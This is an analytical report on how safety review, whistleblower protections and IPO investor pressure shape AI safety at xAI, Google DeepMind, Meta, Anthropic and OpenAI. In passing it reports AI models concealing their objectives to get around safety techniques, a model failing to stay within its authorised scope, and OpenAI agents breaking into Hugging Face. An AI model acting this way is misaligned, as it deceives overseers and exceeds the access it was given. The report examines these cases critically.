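xAI's best-known safety appointment was an outsider. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, became its safety adviser in 2023, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference profile. He says he holds no equity in xAI and takes a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest, TIME reported. xAI therefore had no financial hold over him. But advisers do not normally have staff, a budget or the right to stop a release, so his influence depended on whether the company's leaders listened.

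Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI and a University of Toronto computer scientist, led the company's AI safety work, according to Observer (2026). He announced his departure on 10 February 2026, eight days after SpaceX bought xAI and at a time he considered unusually consequential. In his farewell post, he predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would probably be running within a year and said he wanted to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026).

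Ba was the sixth of xAI's 12 founders to leave. Kyle Kosic had returned to OpenAI in 2024, Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin had left in 2025, and Greg Yang had stepped back in January 2026 because of Lyme disease. Tony Wu, who led work on reasoning, announced that he was leaving the day before Ba did. By late March, most of the others had also left.

The founders' departures are weak evidence about safety, because their stated reasons varied and Ba and Wu seemed to leave on good terms. The merger may also have made leaving easier. Several former staff used money from the merger to start their own companies, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

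Two former employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge were much more critical. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI, according to Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make the model more unhinged because he saw safety as a form of censorship. Two unhappy former employees may not be representative, and "zero" is probably an exaggeration, since xAI had published a safety framework and restricted Grok's images. But their accounts are consistent with the earlier report that only two or three people worked on safety in January.

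Musk said that xAI had reorganised as it grew, which "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". In reply to critics on X, he said safety was everyone's job at xAI and dismissed separate safety departments as powerless bodies meant to reassure outsiders.

Some safety departments fit that description, and engineers who feel responsible for safety will catch problems that a separate team would miss. But a company that relies on them alone has only the first line of defence. SpaceX's rockets are a poor precedent, because the Federal Aviation Administration can ground a rocket after a failure even if SpaceX's engineers disagree. SpaceX's worker safety record is also mixed. In 2023, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries there, including amputations and one death, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*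 (2026). SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains workers extensively.

It is unclear who is in charge of Grok's safety now, and Musk remains the only person outsiders can confidently hold responsible. xAI's August 2025 framework provided for "risk owners" to deal with particular dangers but did not name them. Hendrycks was still an adviser in February 2026 but may have left since. The developer has changed its name again, from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, for SpaceX Super Intelligence, as the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали* (2026).

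### The lawsuit by a former xAI engineer

On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX listed, Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court. He claims that Ba dismissed him for raising concerns about Grok's safety. The fullest account is *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight. No court has tested its claims.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and at first reported directly to Musk. After a promotion that December, he reported to Ba. He says he complained repeatedly that xAI spent too little on safety and that Grok might give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 he proposed strengthening tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. Kim says Ba answered such warnings with "AI safety is useless" and, on another occasion, "AI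 will kill us all anyway".

That month Grok praised Hitler on X, and Kim moved to the safety team full-time. He and Hendrycks studied Grok's political and racial bias. Kim says he found that the newest model systematically discriminated against certain racial groups because of how xAI had trained it. He sent a report to the legal department in August and later presented his findings to Musk.

On Friday 12 September, Kim gave Musk an update. He says Musk told him that Ba could not name any rubric that xAI used to evaluate its models. The following Monday, Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting. Hendrycks objected that the dismissal had no basis, but Ba had Kim end the call. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and says he got no reply. Most of the safety team left afterwards, according to the complaint.

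If this account is right, Kim could speak to the chief executive, the legal department and a respected outside adviser, which is access that many safety researchers want. That access did not protect him from the manager he was criticising. His account does not mention the directors.

The former employees who spoke to The Verge blamed Musk, but Kim says Musk expected xAI to follow the law and test its models properly, and that Ba disobeyed. He also claims that Ba misrepresented a coding model, Grok Code 1, in August 2025 to avoid testing required in the EU, and that Musk had to intervene. Both accounts could be partly true, because a chief executive can want legal compliance while disliking restrictions on what his chatbot says. Kim says Musk wanted the models to reject anything Musk saw as "woke". Even if Musk did want more safety testing, he left Ba in charge of it.

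Claims Journal reported that neither company immediately commented on the suit. It is unclear whether either has since filed a defence, and no ruling appears to be public. The companies might argue that Ba ended the project because it was going badly. Kim says Ba first gave that reason but then changed his explanation several times, and that xAI also wanted to stop some of his shares from vesting.

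The companies could also argue that Kim was warning about dangers, not illegal conduct. His main claim depends on a California law that protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law. His lawyers cite a federal ban on distributing bomb-making information, but that ban generally requires knowing that the recipient intends a violent crime. They also cite a California statement of AI policy that people "should" not face discrimination from AI systems. Although Kim does not have to prove that xAI actually broke a law, the California law is still a difficult way to protect someone who worried that a model might help kill people.

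Kim's case against SpaceX looks weaker than his case against xAI. SpaceX did not own xAI when Ba dismissed him. Kim's lawyers write that SpaceX has since taken on xAI's liabilities, but the February merger seems to have left those liabilities with the subsidiary. Naming SpaceX could still increase the award, because Kim wants punitive damages in proportion to the defendants' ability to pay.

The suit could also produce evidence that SpaceX's shareholders would struggle to obtain through private arbitration, because Kim has demanded a jury trial in open court. xAI's test results and Ba's messages could become public at trial, though probably not if the case settles early. Hendrycks would be an obvious witness. He is also close to Kim professionally, since the Center for AI Safety announced Kim as its president a week before Kim sued. Ba now works at the University of Toronto, according to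 Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*, and Kim has not sued him personally.

### Review at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has more formal review than xAI. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out levels of ability at which a model could become dangerous without extra safeguards. When tests suggest a model is nearing one of these levels, staff draw up a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must approve. These can include Google DeepMind's two internal councils and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. But the framework does not specify which body makes the final decision, or whether one can block a model that another has approved.

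According to Google's technical reports on Gemini, a group outside the development team does some of the testing. This group runs "assurance evaluations" before release and reports the results to the Responsibility and Safety Council. It withholds its test questions from the developers so that they cannot train the model to pass. This is a good example of a second line of defence, though everyone involved still works for Google.

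In March 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's executives had for years resisted researchers who wanted to release an early chatbot, at least once because it fell short of the company's safety and fairness standards. Two of the chatbot's lead developers left in 2021 to found a rival, Character.AI. Google lost talented staff and probably its lead in chatbots because of this caution.

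The reviewers had less success after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Davey Alba and Julia Love reported for Bloomberg in April 2023 that members of Google's Responsible Innovation team had judged Google's chatbot, Bard, not ready for release because it could cause harm. Their sources said Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled the assessment. Gennai said she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate. In both accounts, Google's leaders knew of the objection when they released Bard.

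In January 2024, WIRED reported that Google had split up that team and moved most of its members to its trust and safety group. The move ended a central group whose main job was to review projects against Google's AI principles, though it did not necessarily weaken the members' work.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. In February 2021, Google dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, for what it called breaches of its security rules. These events show that Google's managers could remove people whose job was to criticise its technology, but they predate Google DeepMind and are not evidence of how its present councils behave.

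### Review at Meta

Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team considers the results of risk assessments and can ask for more tests, demand stronger safeguards or approve the release. The framework gives the safety staff no veto. Mark Zuckerberg can replace anyone on the leadership team, so in practice he can make the final decision.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seems to have approved minors' access to AI companions despite safety staff's warnings that the chatbots could engage in sexual conversations. Jeff Horwitz reported this for Reuters in January 2026, citing internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit. Meta replied that the state had chosen the documents selectively, and that they showed Zuckerberg wanting to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

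Review can also fail because the reviewers approve something they should refuse. In August 2025 Horwitz reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved those rules, so giving them a stronger veto would have made no difference. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

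Meta has reorganised its safety staff several times. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to the group building generative AI products, saying this would help them develop AI responsibly. There is a reasonable case for the change, because a researcher who sits with the product team hears about problems earlier and can fix them. But she also reports to the product team's boss and works to its deadlines, so fewer people are left to judge the product from outside. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the organisation that reviewed its products for risks, after automating much of the routine work.

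Some evidence suggests that safety concerns can still delay a release at Meta. In September 2026 Zuckerberg disclosed that the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A delay costs money, so Meta deserves some credit. But Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful. It is also unclear who raised the concerns and whether Meta would still have delayed the model if he had disagreed with them.

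### What protects staff who speak up

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives employees of listed companies some protection if they report fraud. Since 2010 it has expressly covered any subsidiary whose finances are part of the listed company's consolidated accounts. SpaceX's listing therefore extended this protection to staff at xAI's holding company and the businesses beneath it, even though xAI itself has never sold shares to the public. The change did not protect Kim, who lost his job nine months before the listing.

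An employee can report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. If the company retaliates, the employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days of the complaint. The company cannot use an earlier agreement to force the dispute into private arbitration. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. The company can still win if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

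These rules are strong, but they mainly cover fraud. The employee must reasonably believe that the report concerns mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of SEC rules or of a federal law against defrauding shareholders. An engineer who warned that Grok could help someone make anthrax would probably not be protected. She would have a much better claim if SpaceX had told investors that Grok had passed a test for this risk and she reported that it had failed.

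Being part of a listed group extends the law to more AI staff. But a large parent company can make some of their reports less likely to count as reports of fraud, because a false statement about one test of one model is less likely to be material to investors in the whole group.

Employees can also report to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. This gives employees a large incentive to report misleading statements about safety. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that the programme's separate protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Most employees tell their manager first, and the programme does not protect them from retaliation until they also report to the SEC.

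California's SB 53 fills part of the gap. Since January 2026, it has forbidden developers of the most powerful models to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The engineer worried about anthrax could be protected in California if she had good reason to think the danger was real.

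But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who noticed the same danger while building the model might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which would require them to believe the company was acting illegally. The protection for safety staff might have covered the warnings about biological weapons that Kim gave after he joined the safety team, but almost certainly not his findings on racial bias, because they did not concern a catastrophic risk.

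The law also protects staff from the developer, so it may not cover the parent company's employees. If xAI's holding company is the developer, a SpaceX employee who learned that executives had ignored a failed test may not be protected, even if she were the only person willing to tell the directors. SpaceX would remove this gap by dissolving the subsidiary and training Grok itself.

Google DeepMind's staff in London have broader and clearer legal protection than many of their American colleagues when they warn their employer about a dangerous Gemini model. British law covers workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, whether or not the company has misled its investors. The protection does not depend on the size of the danger or on having a job in safety.

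## Investor pressure before and after a public offering

Laws that protect a researcher who warns about a model do not require her managers to act on the warning. If they delay the release, the company may lose revenue that investors expected. Any company with outside investors faces this pressure, but a public offering changes it, because the company must first persuade the public to buy its shares and can then see its share price every trading day. When the developer is part of a larger company, the pressure comes through the parent company's executives, who have made their own promises to investors about AI.

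### The need to show growth

Investors in an AI company are mostly paying for profits they hope to see years from now. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or 16 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That price makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, and Anthropic's growth depends on new models. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A safety team that delays a model by three months could therefore noticeably reduce the year's sales.

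Anthropic told investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that competition or very rapid growth could pull it away from its mission and damage its culture, as Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports.

A company can also present safety to investors as a commercial advantage. Anthropic says its mission helps it recruit, and businesses are more likely to buy a model they trust with their files. But customers mainly reward safety they can notice. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons, because most of the victims would be other people.

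A company can also make it easier to delay by promising investors less. Anthropic told investors it did not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates, according to International Business Times.

### What a company can say during an offering

During the "quiet period" around an offering, American securities law limits how a company may promote its shares, so that buyers rely on the prospectus. Anthropic's 1 June announcement that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its filing was a few sentences long, published under an SEC rule that restricts such notices to basic facts. In October, the company cited the quiet period when it declined to answer a columnist's questions about its prospectus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

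A developer in this position may put off explaining an incident, or have lawyers check everything its researchers want to say, just when the public is paying most attention. The rules can also be an excuse for silence about safety, but they don't require it, because they generally let a company keep publishing the factual information it normally gives its customers. In September, three months after the draft filing, Dario Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to pace the development of frontier AI.

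The company is legally liable for what it says in the prospectus. The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that Anthropic's warnings about AI used to do it no harm and helped it stand out, but in a prospectus they may put off investors.

In its S-1 filing, Anthropic still warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. That wording is much milder than Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity. Thezvi thought the filing treated extinction briefly and that Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

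### Staff with shares to sell

Reporters expected the listing to make thousands of Anthropic's current and former employees millionaires on paper, according to The Paypers. According to The Tech Portal, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day, but most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders up to 365.

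An employee with 100,000 shares held about $9.7 million in stock at the first day's closing price of $97.17, but could not yet sell $8.7 million of it. If the price fell by a fifth before the restriction ended, she would lose about $1.75 million on the restricted shares. That gives her a strong reason not to start a public argument about safety in those months, and it gives her colleagues a reason to resent her if she does.

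OpenAI's employees had similar sums at stake when they helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023. According to a paper described in Fortune (2026), the board's attempt to protect safety harmed both investors and safety, because the directors who cared about safety and several leading researchers left.

Once staff can sell their shares, the effect may reverse. Someone with several million dollars in the bank can resign or criticise her employer without worrying about her next salary. But the money also lets safety researchers leave when the company most needs them.

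Research on patents suggests that departures after a listing can be serious. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared American companies that completed a public offering with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the stock market drops soon after they file, a drop that has little to do with the quality of their research. Bernstein used these market movements to separate the effect of listing from other differences between the two groups.

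The companies that listed kept producing about as many patents, but other inventors cited those patents about 40 per cent less, which suggests the work was less original. Skilled inventors left, and the inventors who stayed became less productive. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new people and buying technology.

Safety research resembles the kind of work that suffered, because it is exploratory and rarely brings in revenue quickly. But the companies Bernstein studied were mostly much smaller than today's AI developers and filed to go public in the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s, and patent citations do not measure safety. The finding also doesn't fit xAI well, since most of its founders left before SpaceX listed.

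### Quarterly results

A listed company reports its results every three months, and investors compare them with analysts' forecasts. Managers dislike missing a forecast even slightly. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Roughly 80 per cent said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target.

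*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel, 2017) examined whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts affects workers' safety. Using injury records that American workplaces had sent to the federal safety regulator, it compared companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts, and so had probably strained to reach them, with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably.

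Injury rates were 5 to 15 per cent higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts than at other companies. About one worker in 24 was injured in a year at these companies, compared with one in 27 at the others. These companies also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending. The difference in injury rates was larger where unions were weaker and where injuries raised the company's insurance premiums less.

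The result on insurance is probably the most relevant to AI, because it suggests that companies under pressure cut safety most where the harm costs them least. The other results apply less well. Investors in AI companies currently watch revenue more than profit, so the companies are tempted to release a model early rather than to save on safety salaries. Injuries are also common enough to count, while dangerous releases are rare and only a few companies could make one.

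A large parent company has some advantage under investor pressure. If Gemini has a bad quarter, Alphabet still has advertising revenue, whereas Yeni Şafak notes that Anthropic has no other business to offset a downturn. A parent that wanted to protect its AI safety work could fund it from its other businesses, but a parent could also cut that work without outsiders noticing.

Quarterly reporting gives managers one reason to be careful. If an unsafe model drives customers away, managers will have to explain the lost revenue to analysts within a few months.

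### Spending that only revenue can cover

Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Some of these commitments may not be binding. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion whatever happens to its business, and that cancellable or planned contracts could nearly double that amount. But $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the same rate.

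Customers mostly pay Anthropic for what they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Anthropic warned that slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Companies short of money seem to take less care. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injuries at American companies rose with debt and after falls in cash flow, and declined after cash windfalls. Raising money through an offering could therefore improve safety.

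Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before a company approves a launch, its finance chief should model a 90-day delay. This would show which computing bills would continue and how the delay would affect cash, forecasts and pay. Sharma is concerned that a company may have the formal power to pause but be unable to afford to use it.

Anthropic could probably afford a 90-day delay, but its share price is a much bigger obstacle than the lost revenue. If the delay cost a quarter of one quarter's revenue, the company would lose about $4.2 billion, or 3 per cent of the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it had at the end of September, before the offering. If investors took the delay as a sign that growth was ending and the shares fell by 10 per cent from the offer price, shareholders would lose about $110 billion on paper.

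Fixed commitments could even make delaying a new model's release more useful. Anthropic would already have paid for the computers meant to serve the model's customers, so its safety team could use them to run more tests at little extra cost, unless other teams took them first.

### Whether staying private would help

If these pressures came mainly from the stock market, private companies should do less harm to other people than public ones. In *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020), Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster compared the two groups' greenhouse gas emissions, using American data from 2007 to 2016 and allowing for differences such as industry and location.

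Independent private companies polluted less than listed ones and were less likely to incur penalties from the environmental regulator. But private companies backed by investment firms did no better than listed ones. Among listed companies, emissions were lower where mutual funds owned more of the shares and where the board was larger.

The study cannot prove that ownership caused the difference, because owners choose whether to list and careful owners may prefer to stay private. But it suggests that owners seeking a financial return matter more than the listing itself. OpenAI is closer to the study's investor-backed companies than to its independent ones, so delaying its offering may relieve less pressure than it appears to.

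### SpaceX before and after its listing

TechCrunch reported that within days of the February merger, Musk reorganised xAI into four main teams, which worked on Grok, coding, image and video generation, and the Macrohard software project. Musk said only that the company had outgrown its old structure, though an owner about to sell shares has good reason to drop weak projects and make a business easier to explain.

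xAI's safety problems started too early for the offering to be their main cause. Devin Kim's complaint puts the departure of most of the safety team after his dismissal in September 2025, months before SpaceX bought the company. The need for a successful offering may have discouraged SpaceX from rebuilding the team, though there is no direct evidence of that either.

SpaceX also found a way to earn money from AI without selling Grok when it leased computing capacity to Anthropic in May 2026 for $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, or about 80 per cent of everything SpaceX earned in 2025. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* noted that the monthly figure became public through SpaceX's filing, not Anthropic's.

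The companies have since enlarged the deal. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on terms that run into 2029, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That would be about $37 billion a year, twice SpaceX's total revenue in 2025.

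The lease could make Grok safer. SpaceX now has large AI income that does not depend on features such as "Spicy" mode, so it could withdraw them without much effect on its financial results. But it could also decide that Grok is no longer worth much investment, including in safety.

The lease makes a pause more expensive for Anthropic, which would owe SpaceX about $9.3 billion over a 90-day delay at the full monthly rate. Anthropic depends on SpaceX, a competitor, for computers, and SpaceX may also be one of its largest customers. Two business customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and many people believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

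SpaceX's shares rose 19 per cent on their first day, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). By then investors could read the warnings about Grok in the prospectus, and Kim had sued three days earlier. The rise does not show that investors were indifferent to safety, because buyers who worried about Grok may already have offered less, which would have lowered the offer price rather than the first day's gain.

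A better test would compare the movement in SpaceX's shares on the day of unexpected safety news with the movement expected from the rest of the market's performance. If the shares normally move in line with the market but fall by 4 per cent on a day when it falls by 3 per cent, the news might explain the extra percentage point.

But the method would miss most safety failures at a company this large. At the offer price, a failure that cost SpaceX $10 billion would reduce its value by about 0.6 per cent. If the shares often move by 3 per cent for unrelated reasons, nobody could distinguish that drop from ordinary movement. The same loss would have been 4 per cent of xAI's $250 billion valuation in the merger, so investors in a separately listed xAI would have been more likely to react.

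The impatience for advances in AI that Axios reported in August is better evidence of what SpaceX's investors wanted.

In November SpaceX laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. They made up most of one of the four teams Musk had set up in February. It is not publicly known whether he was cutting costs for investors, responding to competition or retreating from a product that had caused him legal trouble.

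The effect on safety is just as uncertain. Grok's image tools had produced the sexualised pictures of real people, so a smaller product might do less harm. But if SpaceX keeps it running, fewer people may be left to maintain the filters.

### What investors paid for at Anthropic

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November at $83 a share, and The Paypers reports that the shares closed 17.1 per cent higher on their first day. The day before trading began, a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to Constantin. Investors evidently bought the shares anyway, but the statement gave them little new information about Anthropic's future profits.

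| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 12 June 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Raised in the main offering | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| Value at the offer price | About $1.77 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| First-day change | Up 19% | Up 17.1% |
| Share of revenue from AI | About a third (second quarter, including X) | Substantially all |

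In early October, before the offering, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. They lowered their estimate to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to about $1.2 or $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe, published during the same period, may have contributed, but the reports attribute the lower valuations to its finances and the market.

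Anthropic was fairly open about what safety might cost shareholders. It warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors. Sharma notes that it also described delaying, restricting or withholding models after an assessment. The New Republic reports that Anthropic might also have to withdraw or retrain a model that customers were already using, at significant expense.

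These warnings make a future delay easier to defend. Shareholders who read them can hardly claim that Anthropic hid the possibility, and its directors already have a legal duty to balance profit against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this legal status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. A lower price would be a cost of the arrangement, but investors who paid it would have less reason to complain later.

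Anthropic also gave investors reasons to expect rapid AI development. Thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI help build better AI, that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails, and that it will not slow down on its own. He thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to fund a race towards more independent AI, even though it admitted that its safety work might not keep up.

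Investors who wanted more caution could do little to enforce Anthropic's arrangements. Sharma reports that an outside group would have to hold 10 per cent of most of the voting shares for a year before it could sue to enforce the company's trust.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up with the models' dangers. Anthropic removed that promise from the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

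Critics saw the change as preparation for going public. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic kept the promise as its valuation rose from $4 billion to $183 billion, but dropped it at $380 billion. In June, when it was worth $965 billion, the company filed confidentially for a public offering.

Anthropic gave a different reason. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping model training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. By this reasoning, a pause by careful developers alone would let less careful ones determine how fast AI develops.

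The timing of Anthropic's change to its pledge does not establish whether investor pressure caused it. The company's valuation rose at almost every funding round, so any change in 2026 would have come at a record valuation and not long before the listing. Investors who bought in at the $380 billion valuation had also paid by 12 February, before the change took effect, although some may have known it was coming. A board paper that weighed the pledge against the offering would be much better evidence, but none is public.

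Anthropic was also willing to lose business that same month. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk, as Nolan recounts. The dispute is still in court, and Anthropic warned investors that it could put off customers whatever the outcome.

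*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the charge of hypocrisy is mistaken, and that the real issue is who can still slow or stop work on Anthropic's next model once the company is listed. Refusing the Pentagon was costly, but it did not require Anthropic to fall behind its competitors, as a pause would.

Anthropic's safety reason for keeping up with OpenAI is plausible, but hard to separate from a commercial one. If it fell behind, it would lose influence over how the industry handles safety, and its shares would probably fall too. Its leaders could sincerely believe they were acting for safety, while concern about the share price made that easier to believe.

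Whatever the motive, dropping the pledge left Anthropic more exposed to pressure from investors. Managers could previously tell shareholders that a firm rule required a delay. Now they must more often defend a delay as their own judgement, and shareholders can point to a competitor that did not wait.

The new policy includes a check on this. According to Sharma, Amodei and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate. But if they rely heavily on the argument that other developers already create much of the risk, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. The extra approval is sensible because the company could make this argument at almost any time, and it is especially tempting when a competitor is ahead.

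### OpenAI's delayed listing

OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list so it can see how the market receives Anthropic, according to Yeni Şafak. Altman called going public this year "ill-advised". But in October OpenAI sought private funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and told investors that growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra, The Paypers reports.

During this period, OpenAI shelved the public release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was seeking money from investors at the time, and it gave up a product it could have shown them.

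This is good evidence that a company that needs to raise money will sometimes still hold a model back. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to do so. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and another incident soon after a release could have frightened customers and investors far more than a delay. OpenAI also had a successful model on sale. A harder test would be whether it held back a dangerous model that it needed to catch up with a competitor.

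Being private probably made OpenAI's decision easier. It had no quarterly forecast to miss, and its employees did not see the share price fall the next day. If OpenAI lists in 2027, it will have to consider both its forecast and its share price the next time a model fails its tests.

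## How developers inside larger companies compare on safety

In September 2026 the public learned that OpenAI, a private company, had shelved a model over safety concerns, and that Meta, a listed one, had delayed a model for similar reasons. Finding out whether belonging to a larger company makes an AI developer less careful requires comparing many developers, not just two, on the same measures, such as independent ratings, published test results and openness about accidents. On these measures, developers inside larger companies don't look clearly worse than separate ones, though there are too few companies to be confident.

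### Two ratings of safety practice

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a company survey. Each company's overall score is its average across the six areas, with an A counting as 4 points and an F as 0.

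In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers only on their published safety frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best existing one on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent.

| Developer | Form | Index, overall | Index, governance | Framework, overall | Framework, governance |
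|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Inside Alphabet | 2.01 (C) | C− | 20% | 11% |
| Meta | Division | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | 21% | 15% |
| Alibaba Cloud | Inside Alibaba | 0.87 (D−) | D− | Not scored | Not scored |
| xAI | Inside SpaceX since February 2026 | 0.65 (F) | F | 16% | 16% |
| Microsoft | Division | Not graded | Not graded | 18% | 24% |
| Amazon | Division | Not graded | Not graded | 18% | 22% |
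| Nvidia | Division | Not graded | Not graded | 16% | 23% |
| Naver | Inside a South Korean internet group | Not graded | Not graded | 10% | 17% |
| Anthropic | Separate | 2.66 (C+) | B | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Separate | 2.28 (C) | C | 33% | 35% |
| Z.ai | Separate | 0.88 (D−) | F | Not scored | Not scored |
| DeepSeek | Separate | 0.47 (F) | F | Not scored | Not scored |
| Mistral | Separate | 0.33 (F) | F | Not scored | Not scored |
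| G42 | Separate | Not graded | Not graded | 24% | 38% |
| Magic | Separate | Not graded | Not graded | 11% | 10% |
| Cohere | Separate | Not graded | Not graded | 8% | 7% |

The four embedded developers average 1.21 on the index, and the five separate ones average 1.32. That difference is about a third of the step from a C to a C+. Scores vary far more within each group, from 0.65 to 2.01 among embedded developers and from 0.33 to 2.66 among separate ones.

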